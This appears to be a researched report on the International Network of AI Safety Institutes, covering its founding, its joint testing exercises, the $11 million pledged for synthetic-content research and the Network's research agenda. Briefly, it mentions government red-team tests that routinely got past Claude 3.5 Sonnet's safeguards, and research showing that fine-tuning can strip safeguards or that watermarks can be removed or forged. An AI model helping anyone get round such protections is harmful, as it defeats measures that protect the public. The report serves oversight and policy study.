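# The AI Safety Institute Network's Work on Synthetic Content and Risk Assessment

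## What did the AI safety institutes agree to work on in San Francisco?

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), a group of government bodies that study and test advanced AI systems, held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its members agreed to work on three subjects: the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of AI models, and risk assessment for advanced AI systems. The ten founding members were the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, France, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) listed the same ten members in July 2026 in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), though by then the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

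### The institutes and how they came together

An AI safety institute is a technical office that a government runs or backs to find out what advanced AI systems can do and how they might cause harm. In the Network's mission statement (2024), the members also gave these offices the job of suggesting remedies. The British and American governments announced the first two institutes in November 2023, around the time of an AI safety summit in England. Both governments wanted the technical capacity to evaluate the newest models, according to TIME's report from San Francisco. In the week of the San Francisco meeting, the two institutes published the results of tests on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic, which they had carried out before its release. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get round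 the safeguards meant to stop it from answering harmful requests. Both concluded that users could routinely get round those safeguards.

Not every member's office is called a safety institute. The EU, for instance, takes part through the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network" in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Six months later the US Departments of Commerce and State invited the institutes to San Francisco to launch the network.

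The governments that signed in Seoul are not quite the same as those that joined the Network. Germany and Italy signed but joined only as members of the EU. Kenya joined without having signed. China did neither, and TIME remarked on its absence amid growing tension with the United States over AI.

The mission statement commits the members to cooperate on research, testing, guidance on how to interpret tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. These commitments are soft, since the members worded each one as something they "plan" to do and qualified it with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". In San Francisco they agreed on a programme of work, with the US institute as first chair, but each government remained free to decide what to do with the results.

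### Three tracks, with Paris as the next stop

The meeting was a working session for specialists, and the members were joined by AI developers, academics, civil society groups and scientists from governments outside the Network. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that housed the US institute, set out the programme in *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network ...* (2024). The hosts had picked three topics they thought urgently needed international coordination and gave each its own track. Participants were to carry the work forward to the AI Action Summit, which France would host in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

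On synthetic content, the members outlined a research agenda, and governments and philanthropies promised more than $11 million for work in this area. The members also began drafting common principles on good practice in making generative AI more secure, reliable, private, transparent and accessible, and hoped to share them in Paris. According to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024), the discussion covered techniques that show where a piece of content came from and measures inside models and systems that reduce harmful or illegal output. The Commission added that technical methods would need support from education, regulation and the market. Australia and Canada co-led the full agenda, the *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025), which appeared on 14 July 2025, five months after the Paris summit.

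The risk assessment track had its main product ready on the first day. The EU AI Office, working with the UK, had coordinated the *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), a two-page text on six qualities that a good assessment should have. Before the Paris summit, members planned to collect advice on how to apply these and draw up a roadmap towards a common approach, but neither NIST nor the Commission named a document for the track to deliver at the summit.

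Singapore co-led the testing track, according to *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025) from its digital ministry, MDDI. The track covered foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build chatbots and other products, and was meant to expand a small joint trial in time for the Paris summit. In that trial, which the members described in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the US, UK and Singapore institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same school mathematics problems. Singapore first measured 89.9% correct and the US 96.4%. The gap came from how the teams capped the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its answers, and Singapore's figure rose to 96.2% after a correction. The Paris exercise, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), covered ten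 languages, and human reviewers caught errors by the automated graders, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi. In July 2025 every member except the United States joined a third exercise, on AI agents, models that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the two AI models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

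### Why synthetic content?

The US institute had argued for this topic a month before the meeting, in NIST's *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content*, a call to action dated 17 October 2024. The paper granted that synthetic content is not harmful in itself and has good uses, but listed harms that people already suffer from it: AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM), fraud, impersonation and copyright violations. It also warned that the spread of synthetic content would make information less reliable and reduce people's trust in it. NIST's announcement for the San Francisco meeting attributed the urgency to how much easier, faster and cheaper it has become for anyone to produce this material at scale.

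The institute also argued that the available remedies had known weaknesses. Researchers had already devised ways to mark AI-generated content, authenticate genuine content, detect fakes and keep models from producing harmful material. But they did not know how to make the marks robust enough, the authentication systems had security gaps, and nobody knew how their adoption would affect the flow of information in different countries. The institute also wanted social science research on questions such as how synthetic content affects trust and what happens when people use generative AI in teaching, counselling and caregiving. It addressed the appeal to funders as well as researchers, which helps explain why funding was on offer in November.

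This is a weak case for putting synthetic content ahead of other AI risks, because the institute gave no figures for how common any of the harms were and did not compare them with other dangers. Other speakers in San Francisco were concerned about different risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a panel there that he worried about people losing control of AI systems, and about future models helping someone to commit bioterrorism or undermine cybersecurity.

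Synthetic content was probably a convenient place to start for two reasons. First, governments hardly disagree about its worst forms. The Network's research agenda records broad agreement that AI-generated CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual pictures of real people made or shared without their consent, are unacceptable. Second, the United States had already begun work on the subject. A 2023 presidential order had defined synthetic content, and NIST had spent months collecting comments on a guidance report, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024). It released the final version for the San Francisco meeting.

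### The basic terms

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that algorithms, including AI, have generated or significantly altered. A voicemail in a cloned voice clearly qualifies. But if a photo app erases a stranger from a holiday picture and fills in the background, most of the picture is still real, and NIST accepts that people may disagree about whether such a change is significant.

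A safeguard is a measure that developers build into a model, or into the system around it, to stop harmful outputs. For example, an image generator might refuse to turn a colleague's photo into a nude. Safeguards act when someone tries to make the content. Once the content is circulating, the Network relies on content transparency techniques, its umbrella term for methods that show where a piece of content came from and how it has changed.

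One such method is the watermark, a signal embedded in the content itself, in the pixels of a picture or the choice of words in a text. It is meant to be hard to remove and possible to detect later. A familiar example is the agency name printed across a stock photo preview. Watermarks can also be invisible, so that only software can detect them.

Provenance metadata is information attached to a file, separate from the content itself, that records the file's origin and edits. An example is the time and place that a phone stores with each photo. Anyone with a copy of the file can alter an unsigned record. A cryptographic signature makes tampering detectable, because it no longer matches if somebody changes the content or the record. It shows only who or what signed the record, not that the record is true. Metadata is also easy to lose, since many online platforms strip at least some of it from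 uploaded files, partly to protect users' privacy.

When a file has no watermark or metadata, a content-based detector has to judge from the content alone. It looks for traces that AI models tend to leave, such as statistical regularities in text or patterns among pixels, and often returns a probability that AI made the content. A teacher who pastes a student's essay into a website to check whether a chatbot wrote it is using such a detector. The Network's research agenda cites this situation as one in which detectors are unreliable.

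The other track is risk assessment, which means working out what harm an AI system could do, how likely and severe it would be, and what to do about it. Suppose a company is about to release a voice-cloning app. It might measure how well the app imitates a stranger from a short recording, ask how scammers would use it and whom they would hurt, and compare its findings with a limit it had set in advance. The measurement alone would be a test. In a risk assessment, the company also considers what the result means for people outside the laboratory and uses it to make a decision. In the joint statement, the members focused on advanced AI systems, whose uses and misuses are hard to predict because the systems can do so many different things. They wanted assessment to start before release and continue after it.

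### Timeline, May 2024 to July 2026

Several of the Network's later meetings took place alongside large machine-learning conferences. The UK government, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), described the San Diego meeting as a chance for closer exchange between government, academia and industry. The United States continued to attend meetings even when it left the joint work to others. The Australian Department of Industry lists it among those present in Vancouver in July 2025, when the other members published the third testing exercise.

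- 21 May 2024: Ten countries and the EU adopt the Seoul Statement of Intent.
- 17 October 2024: The US institute issues its call to action on synthetic content.
- 20–21 November 2024: The Network launches in San Francisco and endorses the joint statement.
- 10 February 2025: The Network publishes its second joint test as the Paris summit opens.
- 14 July 2025: The research agenda on synthetic content appears.
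- July 2025: Network directors meet in Vancouver, and members publish the third joint test.
- December 2025: Members meet in San Diego, the Network takes its new name, and the UK becomes its coordinator.
- February 2026: UK AISI publishes the members' first points of agreement on testing, in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.
- July 2026: Members meet in Seoul and complete their first best practice guide for outside evaluators.

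## How was the $11 million made up, and what did it pay for?

The $11 million was the sum of six separate pledges, three from government bodies and three from private funders. Each funder controlled its own money and chose its own researchers. By late 2026, none appeared to have published an account linking its pledge to particular research on synthetic content. Australia and South Korea have both done such research since the announcement, though it is hard to say how much they would have done anyway. The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) pledged the largest sum for a single year, but most of that money probably never reached a researcher, because the US government began closing the agency two months after the announcement.

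### The six pledges and their total

NIST set out the pledges in its announcement of 20 November 2024.

| Funder | Amount | Period | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAID | $3.8 million | US fiscal year 2025 | Capacity building, research and deployment of safe and responsible AI in partner countries, including research on reducing synthetic content risks |
| CSIRO, Australia's national science agency | A$2.2 million ($1.42 million) a year | No end date given | Research to identify and reduce the risks of synthetic content |
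| South Korea, through its AI safety institute | $1.8 million a year, $7.2 million in all | Four years | Research and development on detecting, preventing and reducing the risks of synthetic content |
| John S. and James L. Knight Foundation | $3 million | None given | Scholarship in line with the research agenda |
| AI Safety Fund | $1 million | None given | Support for the research agenda, with a focus on safeguards that reduce risks to security and public safety from model outputs |
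| Omidyar Network | $250,000 | 2025 | Support for the research agenda |

The pledges add up to the advertised "more than $11 million" if each recurring pledge is counted for a single year. In millions of US dollars, the sum is 3.8 + 1.42 + 1.8 + 3 + 1 + 0.25 = 11.27. Counting all four years of Korea's pledge raises the total to 16.67, and it would reach 20.93 if Australia also paid for four years.

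Some of the $11.27 million, however, was for work other than research on synthetic content. USAID meant to support safe and responsible AI in general in the countries where it worked. Research on synthetic content was one part of that, and NIST gave no figure for it. USAID could have met its pledge while spending nearly all of the money on, say, training civil servants to use AI responsibly. Without USAID's money, one year of the pledges comes to $7.47 million. The AI Safety Fund's pledge was also loosely worded, since "model outputs" could mean either a faked photograph or a chatbot's advice on making a weapon. Without that pledge as well, the total is $6.47 million.

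The funders announced the money together, and SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, reported that the three countries had "joined forces" with philanthropies to commit it. But NIST described no shared account, common application process or duty to report back. Seven of the Network's ten members promised no money, including the UK, whose institute was the best-resourced of all according to *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024). The research agenda has no budget either. The Network offers it as a reference for members' own planning and to encourage other funders.

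It is also unclear how much of the money was new. NIST wrote that Australia "is investing" its share, which may describe spending CSIRO had already planned.

### What happened to USAID's $3.8 million?

USAID's pledge covered the US fiscal year ending 30 September 2025. Two months into the pledge, a new administration took office, froze most foreign aid and began to dismantle the agency. An employee who had received a termination notice said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down* that USAID had cancelled contracts for software that detects tuberculosis from the sound of a cough and for a famine warning system. It had also dropped a programme with Mozilla to promote "responsible computing" among future AI specialists in Kenya, South Africa and other countries. The cuts to that programme put $1.8 million of federal money at risk.

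The Mozilla programme was similar to what USAID had promised in San Francisco, and one of the countries it served, Kenya, belongs to the Network. Bloomberg Law did not link the programme to the pledge, and the programme may well have come first. But USAID was cancelling existing work of this sort, so it is unlikely to have started much new work.

In a letter about its cancelled grants, USAID (2026) wrote that it was still finishing its closure. It stopped all payments on those grants through letters of credit, which let recipients draw cash from the agency as needed. After that, recipients had to spend their own money and request reimbursement. USAID said it made the change because federal oversight of the withdrawals had been inadequate and the grants were well past the 120-day deadline for closing their books.

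A research group with a cancelled grant on synthetic content could therefore still have claimed its costs, but neither the letter nor Bloomberg Law's report mentions such a group. A web search for later news of the $3.8 million also found nothing.

### Australia's research at CSIRO

CSIRO has more public work on synthetic content than any other funder, but it does not say which of its projects the A$2.2 million a year supports. A web search found no CSIRO page about the pledge.

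Its best-known result concerns deepfakes, realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI, usually of people. CSIRO's *Research reveals major vulnerabilities in deepfake detectors* (2025) describes how its researchers and Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea tested 16 leading detectors. None could reliably identify real-world deepfakes. The fakes they missed included invented faces, faces swapped onto another person's body, and real faces made to copy someone else's expressions.

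Part of the trouble is that a detector is trained on a particular set of examples. One of the 16 was trained on celebrities' faces and did much worse on people who were not famous. The team identified 18 factors that affect detectors' accuracy and drew up a five-step framework for evaluating them, which runs from the type of deepfake to how developers validate the tool. CSIRO's Kristen Moore recommended using several detectors together and more varied data.

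Another CSIRO project is meant to protect images from misuse. The owner adds noise to an image that is too faint for people to notice but keeps AI models from learning from it. CSIRO hopes this could curb deepfakes and intellectual property theft. So far the researchers have confirmed the results only in the laboratory, and the method works only on images, though they plan to extend it to text, music and video. Their paper won a distinguished paper award at a security conference in 2025.

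The pledge probably came too late to make much difference to either paper. A conference had accepted the detector paper by 13 March 2025, less than four months after the San Francisco meeting, and the image-protection paper was on a similar schedule. The researchers must have done most of the work in 2024 or earlier.

Some of CSIRO's other work fits the dates better. In a 2025 talk, *The Evolution of Cybersecurity Research at CSIRO*, Nepal, the head of its cybersecurity group, presented a tool that explains to non-experts why a detector has classified an image as fake. The tool highlights the parts of the image that influenced the detector, describes them in a caption, and then sets out the reasoning in plain prose. It is intended for journalists, investigators and forensic analysts, who need to be able to question the detector's verdict.

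CSIRO has also made longer-term commitments. In December 2024 it announced a research centre with the University of Adelaide and the South Australian government. CSIRO's *Landmark research centre positions Australia for a safe and responsible AI future* lists attributing AI-generated content to trusted sources of data as one of the centre's four themes. Adelaide University's *AI-driven sensemaking and Multi-Detector Fusion for Attributing and Detecting Synthetic Media* advertises a doctoral project under a CSIRO programme. Because detectors generally work on one technique for making fakes and fail on others, the student is to combine several detectors, and also to work on tracing where fakes come from.

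All this could plausibly cost A$2.2 million a year. Outsiders cannot tell whether the pledge added to what CSIRO would have spent anyway. Nepal's slides list synthetic content among the group's subjects but give no figure for it, though they do for other programmes, such as A$12.25 million for research on the security of 6G networks and more than A$4 million for quantum AI.

### South Korea's four-year programme

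South Korea's pledge was the most specific of the six, giving an annual sum, a duration and a named institute. If the first year was 2025, the institute should have spent about $3.6 million by the end of 2026, with two years of the pledge remaining. Web searches in Korean and English found no accounts for this money.

The Korean AI safety institute opened in November 2024 at ETRI, a large government-funded research institute for electronics and telecommunications. In Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*, the safety institute's first director, Kim, said that 24 companies and institutions had formed a consortium around it, and that the companies and universities had each presented what they could contribute. The newspaper also noted that the institute was short of staff for international work.

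The Korea AI Safety Institute's description of its research does not show whether the promised money arrived. Its page *AI Safety Research* has a single entry for cybersecurity and deepfake detection together, and names no project, budget or result under it. The institute's 2025 slides on the Network give no information about spending on synthetic content. They do mention that the question of who would chair the Network stayed open after the Paris summit until July. During those months, there was no obvious person to ask the funders about their progress.

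The Korean state pays for deepfake research through several channels, which makes it harder to tell what the $7.2 million funded. *Through the Lens* (2025) examines how well deepfake detectors cope with moiré, the wavy pattern that appears when someone photographs or films a screen. It lists nine grants: seven through the science ministry's agency for planning technology research, one from a police technology programme and one from the National Research Foundation. Most of the grant numbers date from 2024 or earlier, and the acknowledgement doesn't mention the Network or Korea's safety institute. The paper could be part of the Korean effort in a broad sense, but there is no reason to count it towards the $7.2 million.

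ETRI has released Safe LLaVA, a model with built-in safeguards that checks both pictures and text for risks. It announced the model in December 2025 and published a benchmark, HoliSafe, with it. The Network also wanted research on safeguards, but ETRI did not say that the pledge had paid for this work, and a model that recognises a dangerous request does little about fakes that are already circulating.

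In October 2025, Kim said that the institutes were turning from theoretical threats to security risks such as malicious use of AI (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). Malicious use includes fraud with a cloned voice, so this shift need not reduce work on synthetic content. But Kim planned to use a sharp increase in his 2026 funding to expand the institute's testing capacity and deepen partnerships with groups such as the American company Scale AI.

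Australian and Korean researchers have kept working together without a Network fund. Nepal's slides list ETRI and Sungkyunkwan University as partners of CSIRO. Simon Woo, the Korean professor on the detector study, also co-wrote *3D-Sec'25* (Woo, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) with several CSIRO researchers. The paper outlines a workshop on deepfakes and disinformation at a large computer security conference.

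### The AI Safety Fund's call and its 11 grantees

The AI Safety Fund's part is the best documented. The fund dates from late 2023 and has received more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic backers, including Schmidt Sciences and the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran it at first. On 16 December 2024, less than four weeks after the pledge, the fund published a request for proposals, *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024).

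The call was mainly about AI agents, and "synthetic media authentication" was the last of its five topics. For this topic, the fund asked for benchmarks to test whether content transparency techniques are secure, robust, private and fair. It also asked how well watermarks, signed metadata and fingerprinting (which lets software recognise a piece of content it has on record) withstand attempts to remove or forge them. The tests were to cover images, audio, video and text. A project could cost up to $500,000 and last up to a year.

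Researchers who worked on watermarks had reasons not to apply. The fund said it would judge a proposal's impact by whether it made interactions with AI agents more secure and helped to evaluate agents' safety, with no separate test for work on synthetic media. Every project also had to be directly applicable to frontier models, the most advanced ones. The deadline was 31 January 2025, more than five months before the Network published the full research agenda that the money was supposed to support.

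In Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the industry body that the same four companies founded named 11 recipients, who share more than $5 million. They came out of over 100 proposals to several calls, including others on biosecurity and cybersecurity. None of the 11 project titles mentions synthetic content, deepfakes, watermarks or provenance:

- The California Institute of Technology and Faculty AI received money for biosecurity research.
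- Morgan State University, Nemesys Insights and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign are studying cybersecurity and related risks.
- Apollo Research, the Institute for Decentralized AI and the University of Toronto are looking at how to monitor AI agents or regulate their behaviour in groups.
- SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm.
- FutureHouse is building benchmarks for AI that designs experiments.
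- FAR.AI is measuring what its title calls the "safety-adversary gap" in language models.

Judging by their titles, none of these projects appears to have synthetic content as its main subject, even though the Forum says the fund had invited proposals on it. One of them may still touch on the topic. FAR.AI's project sounds closest to research on safeguards.

The fund arguably kept its promise as NIST worded it. The average grant was around $450,000, so two or three would make up $1 million, and nearly any project on the list could count as work on safeguards against dangerous outputs. But the fund appears to have added little to the study of AI-generated content.

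The Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. The Forum intends to spend what is left on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security.

### Which scholars did the Knight Foundation support?

Knight, an American foundation that mainly supports journalism, the arts and local communities, promised $3 million for "scholarship". Web searches found no list of the scholars. American foundations must report their grants to the tax authorities, and *John S. and James L. Knight Foundation*, a page in the fundraising database Kindora, reproduces the larger ones for 2025. None of the listed grants of $800,000 or more has synthetic content in its stated purpose. The closest is $1.26 million to expand the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University.

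This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Knight could easily have divided $3 million into grants below $800,000, and it may pay larger awards in instalments. In February 2025, for example, the University of Florida's *UF Researchers Awarded $918,000 Knight Foundation Grant to Study the Public's Demand* (2025) announced a multi-year project on why people seek out inaccurate information online, but the $918,000 does not appear among the large grants on Kindora's list.

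That Florida project is one of several that would fit the pledge's aims. According to Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, Knight has committed $4 million to the University of Southern California's business school for research on how generative AI is changing democracy and journalism. The school is to match the sum.

Knight also supports a programme of small grants that Authors Alliance, a non-profit organisation for writers, set out in *AI, Authorship, and the Public Interest* (2025). Authors Alliance's *AI, Authorship, and the Public Interest Grant Recipients* (2025) describes one grant for a project on synthetic content. Two associations of archivists and film researchers will study how archives can authenticate their holdings and defend them against manipulation as AI-altered media spread. They plan working groups, surveys and public discussions on provenance, licensing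 and copyright.

None of these announcements mentions the Network. A search of Knight's tax filings could also miss relevant work, as the archive project shows. When Knight funds researchers through an intermediary, its own records name the intermediary, and the researchers appear only in someone else's announcement. Knight may well have kept its promise several times over, but nobody has published anything connecting its grants to that promise.

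### Omidyar's $250,000

Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, worded its pledge the most vaguely of all, promising a sum in 2025 "in support of the research agenda". Kindora's *Omidyar Network Fund* lists the larger grants from the organisation's tax filing, and two of them could be the promised money. The Rochester Institute of Technology received $275,000 for a project called "Usable Tools for Deepfake Identification and Mitigation", which closely matches the subject. The Social Science Research Council, an American organisation, received exactly the amount promised, $250,000, for research on artificial intelligence.

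The matching amount is weak evidence, because Omidyar often made grants of $250,000. The filing lists about a dozen, including one to the Associated Press for reporting on the effects of generative AI and others to groups unrelated to the subject. The Rochester grant is the better guess. If that guess is right, Omidyar gave slightly more than it had promised, to a project the Network would surely have welcomed.

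### Should the Network have had a joint fund?

Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, Adan and colleagues had proposed that the Network's members pool some of their money. Until then the Network had managed without a budget because individual governments paid for meetings and joint projects and the UK institute gave a good deal of support. They argued that joint funding could pay for a secretariat to keep projects going between meetings, allow working groups to be more ambitious, and let members with little money take part. Contributions could be voluntary at first and might later follow a formula based on, for instance, the size of each country's economy. Companies and philanthropies could pay for particular projects if the Network had stronger rules on transparency.

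What happened to the $11 million strengthens some of these arguments. A joint fund would have had one call for proposals and one list of grantees, so anybody could have checked whether the grants were about synthetic content. It might also have spread the work across more topics. The Australian and Korean projects that are public focus mostly on detecting deepfakes, and nobody was responsible for noticing what the two countries were leaving out.

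The argument about poorer members also looks stronger. The USAID pledge was the only one of the six meant for work in the agency's partner countries. When USAID closed, no other funder had promised to replace it, and a researcher in Nairobi had no common fund to apply to.

But governments have good reasons to keep control of research money. Ministers have to account for it at home, and they usually have their own laboratories that can start work at once. Governments may also care about different questions. Canada, which made no pledge in San Francisco, has a research programme for its AI safety institute at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the programme gave more than $1 million to eight social science and humanities projects in March 2026. Canada could make that choice without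 persuading nine other governments, some of which might have preferred to fund more research on detectors.

A common fund would also have needed an institution to hold it. Adan and colleagues described the Network as more a gathering of separate bodies than a body in its own right. It had no formal procedure for making decisions, let alone for choosing between grant applications or auditing the recipients. Setting all this up would have been a lot of administration for $11 million. Such arrangements can also fail, as the AI Safety Fund shows. It made the only pledge that came from a pooled fund, and the organisation running it announced its own closure about seven months after the San Francisco meeting.

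A joint fund would have protected researchers only if the United States had paid in before January 2025, although its supporters can point to USAID as proof that the Network should not rely on one government's budget. USAID's share was a third of the advertised total. If members had paid year by year, a joint fund would have had the same shortfall and might have had to cut projects in Australia and South Korea to cover it. With separate pledges, the loss affected only the Americans. Paying in advance would also have been hard to secure, because a government is least willing to do so when it has no say over who receives the money.

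Some members have since pooled money without turning the Network into a fund. UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, which supports research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, lists the Canadian and Australian institutes among its backers, along with OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The first round paid for 60 projects in eight countries, at an average of £450,000 each. One institute handles the applications, and the others can join or stay out. The companies' influence is an obvious worry, since OpenAI alone committed about £5.6 million, equal to a fifth of the first round, for research that bears directly on its own products.

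Philanthropies have reached a similar compromise. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) announced a five-year initiative by ten foundations, co-chaired by Omidyar. Each foundation can make its own grants in line with the common aims, and there is also a shared fund. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reported that the shared fund was giving $8 million to 12 organisations and setting aside $10 million for an open call. Together, these amounts are under 4% of the $500 million, so even funders who like pooling have been slow to give up much control.

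For synthetic content, the Network could have solved most of the problem by publishing a list of grants with the funder, recipient, amount and subject of each. This would have cost almost nothing, and each government would have kept control of its own budget. But it would not have helped Kenya, which needed some of the money to come from other countries. The Alignment Project suggests that members will agree to send money abroad when one of them is willing to handle the administration.

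## What does the research agenda on synthetic content ask for, and who supports it?

In the research agenda, the Network asks scientists and funders to work on 15 topics in four areas: safeguards in AI models, tests of existing content transparency techniques, the spread and social effects of synthetic content, and new techniques. Nine of the ten founding members support it. The exception is the United States, which hosted the meeting where the members announced it. The agenda is not binding, and the Network appears to have published nothing on synthetic content since.

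### From outline to publication

Officials were discussing synthetic content before the Network existed. According to NIST, the US institute had expressed interest in good practice and tools for watermarking and provenance in talks with the EU AI Office. Academics and civil society leaders also raised malicious uses of synthetic content at a listening session with the US institute, according to a readout from the Institute for Advanced Study (2024).

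In November 2024 the members had only an outline. NIST summarised it as three priority topics and added that the members wanted help from social scientists and humanities scholars as well as engineers. At the San Francisco meeting, the members collected comments from one another and from outside experts. The final text does not record who suggested which changes.

Australia and Canada led the work on the full version. Australia had no AI safety institute yet, so it worked through its Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which in early 2026 was still planning to set one up. The two countries published the agenda on 14 July 2025, the day the members were due to start their meeting in Vancouver, according to Yoo's *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes* (2025).

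| Subject | Outline, November 2024 | Agenda, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Develop safeguards in models that prevent the generation and distribution of harmful synthetic content | Evaluate and improve safeguards in models and systems that reduce harmful outputs |
| Existing transparency techniques | Understand how secure and robust they are | Evaluate the techniques and how people implement them, including their reliability, privacy and accessibility |
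| New techniques | Explore novel and emerging methods | Find technical or non-technical ways to support or advance transparency techniques |
| Spread and social effects | No separate topic, only a general call for social science and the humanities | A separate area with four topics |

The biggest change is the new area on social effects. It brought the agenda closer to the US institute's October 2024 call to action, which had asked for research on trust. But the members left out that call's topics on copyright violations, generative AI in counselling and caregiving, and what NIST called digital personhood authentication (ways to check that an online user is a real person).

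The Australian and Canadian texts of the agenda also differ slightly. In the Canadian text, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes limits the area on safeguards to "inherently harmful outputs", while the Australian text has "harmful outputs". The narrower wording fits sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. It fits a cloned voice less well, because a cloned voice does harm only when someone uses it to deceive. A researcher who wants to study safeguards against voice cloning would therefore find more support in the Australian text. The Network also asks for research on how prone models are to produce harmful content, but only in the Australian text.

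### Three kinds of harm

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes starts from three harms of synthetic content. Some content is harmful in itself, such as child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery. Other content imitates real people or organisations, which makes fraud, impersonation and deception easier. The third harm is a loss of trust and individual autonomy. If people can't tell real content from fakes, they may stop trusting institutions and what they see online.

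These harms need different remedies. A label saying that AI made a picture does little for someone whose face appears in a fake nude, so the main remedies are to stop models from making such pictures and to stop people from spreading them. The members note that non-profit groups and companies had already agreed on measures to do this during a model's training, at its release and afterward. Knowing where content came from does help against fraud and the loss of trust, and most of the agenda is about ways to find out.

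Fraud gets less attention than its place on the list suggests. Several of the 15 topics are relevant to it, but none is mainly about it. Transparency techniques also work poorly against some common scams. Someone who gets a call from a cloned voice has no file to inspect and has to decide within minutes whether to send money.

### Safeguards in AI models

The network's members ask how to test and improve safeguards. They are particularly interested in layering them, so that a request that gets past one may still be stopped by the next.

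One topic is how to keep models from making NCII. Researchers had written a lot about possible remedies, but companies with large resources were doing much of the practical work. The members want more independent academics to take part. They suggest work on classifiers that check a model's output and on "concept erasing", or retraining an image model to stop making sexual images while still making other images well.

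Another topic is whether safeguards survive fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use. Early research had found that even small, apparently harmless adjustments can weaken safeguards. Users can fine-tune some closed models as well as open ones, so the members ask for benchmarks that cover both. They also want ways to verify that nobody has secretly removed a model's safeguards.

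The remaining topic is models that handle several kinds of media at once. A harmless picture and a harmless sentence can together lead a model to produce something harmful. A filter that checks each one separately could miss this, so the members want safeguards that work across combinations of media.

### Tests of existing transparency techniques

The members argue that a transparency technique is of limited use if attackers can exploit it. Someone could attach a false history to a file, or destroy its real history with a small edit. Making a technique more robust can also harm privacy. If a watermark is very hard to remove, others may be able to track any personal information it carries without the person's consent. Metadata may be a bigger risk, since it usually contains more information about the content and its creator.

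Several standards for recording where content came from were spreading. The best known is the specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Others include SEAL, an open-source label, the Numbers protocol, which uses a blockchain, and ISCC, a kind of digital fingerprint. The members ask for a map of how these standards interact, because their weaknesses often show only when content moves between devices, programs and platforms.

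They also want better benchmarks for attempts to remove, alter or forge watermarks in images, audio, video and text. A watermark that withstands one type of attack may fail against another, so a good result on a single test is not very informative. Nobody had settled the design question of how a watermark should change when someone edits the content.

The last topic is how to evaluate transparency techniques of every kind, including detectors. The members found a lack of systematic, realistic and standardised tests. They ask how to build test data that resembles the AI-generated content people come across, what to measure besides the usual performance scores, and how to test in more languages.

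### Spread and social effects

Synthetic content was spreading quickly, but the members admit they had "very little understanding" of its effect on public trust. They propose that researchers classify synthetic content by how it affects trust, then work out which threats transparency techniques can address. The remaining threats would need other remedies.

The members also want to know how people use transparency techniques in practice and what discourages them. For instance, they want to know whether users understand labels, whether labels change what people believe or do, who should be able to see information about where content came from, and when people should be able to opt out. These questions matter because the techniques work only if a large part of the population uses them. A company can test a watermark in its own laboratory, but it can't learn there whether people in different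 cultures understand a label the same way.

A third topic is the harm that measures to address synthetic content might do, especially outside the Global North. Civil society groups such as WITNESS, a human rights organisation, had begun to examine how content authentication systems could violate people's rights. Some of these measures may also widen existing digital divides. For example, if news sites started to treat unsigned photos as suspect, someone with an old phone that cannot sign its pictures would find it harder to get a real photo believed. The members call for much more evidence on such effects.

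The last topic in this area is how to confirm that content is real. The members ask whether people could misuse authentication systems to discredit real material, and how much AI can edit a picture before it should no longer count as real. The second question is partly about values, so better measurement alone will not settle it.

### New approaches

This area has five topics. The most specific is designing text watermarks that survive translation. Existing watermarks did not, so someone could remove one from an English text by translating it, perhaps without knowing the text had one.

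The members also want better content-based detectors and a benchmark to compare them. Early research suggested that detectors were more likely to wrongly flag English essays as AI-generated when the writers had learned English as a second language. The members want researchers to measure and reduce these false positives.

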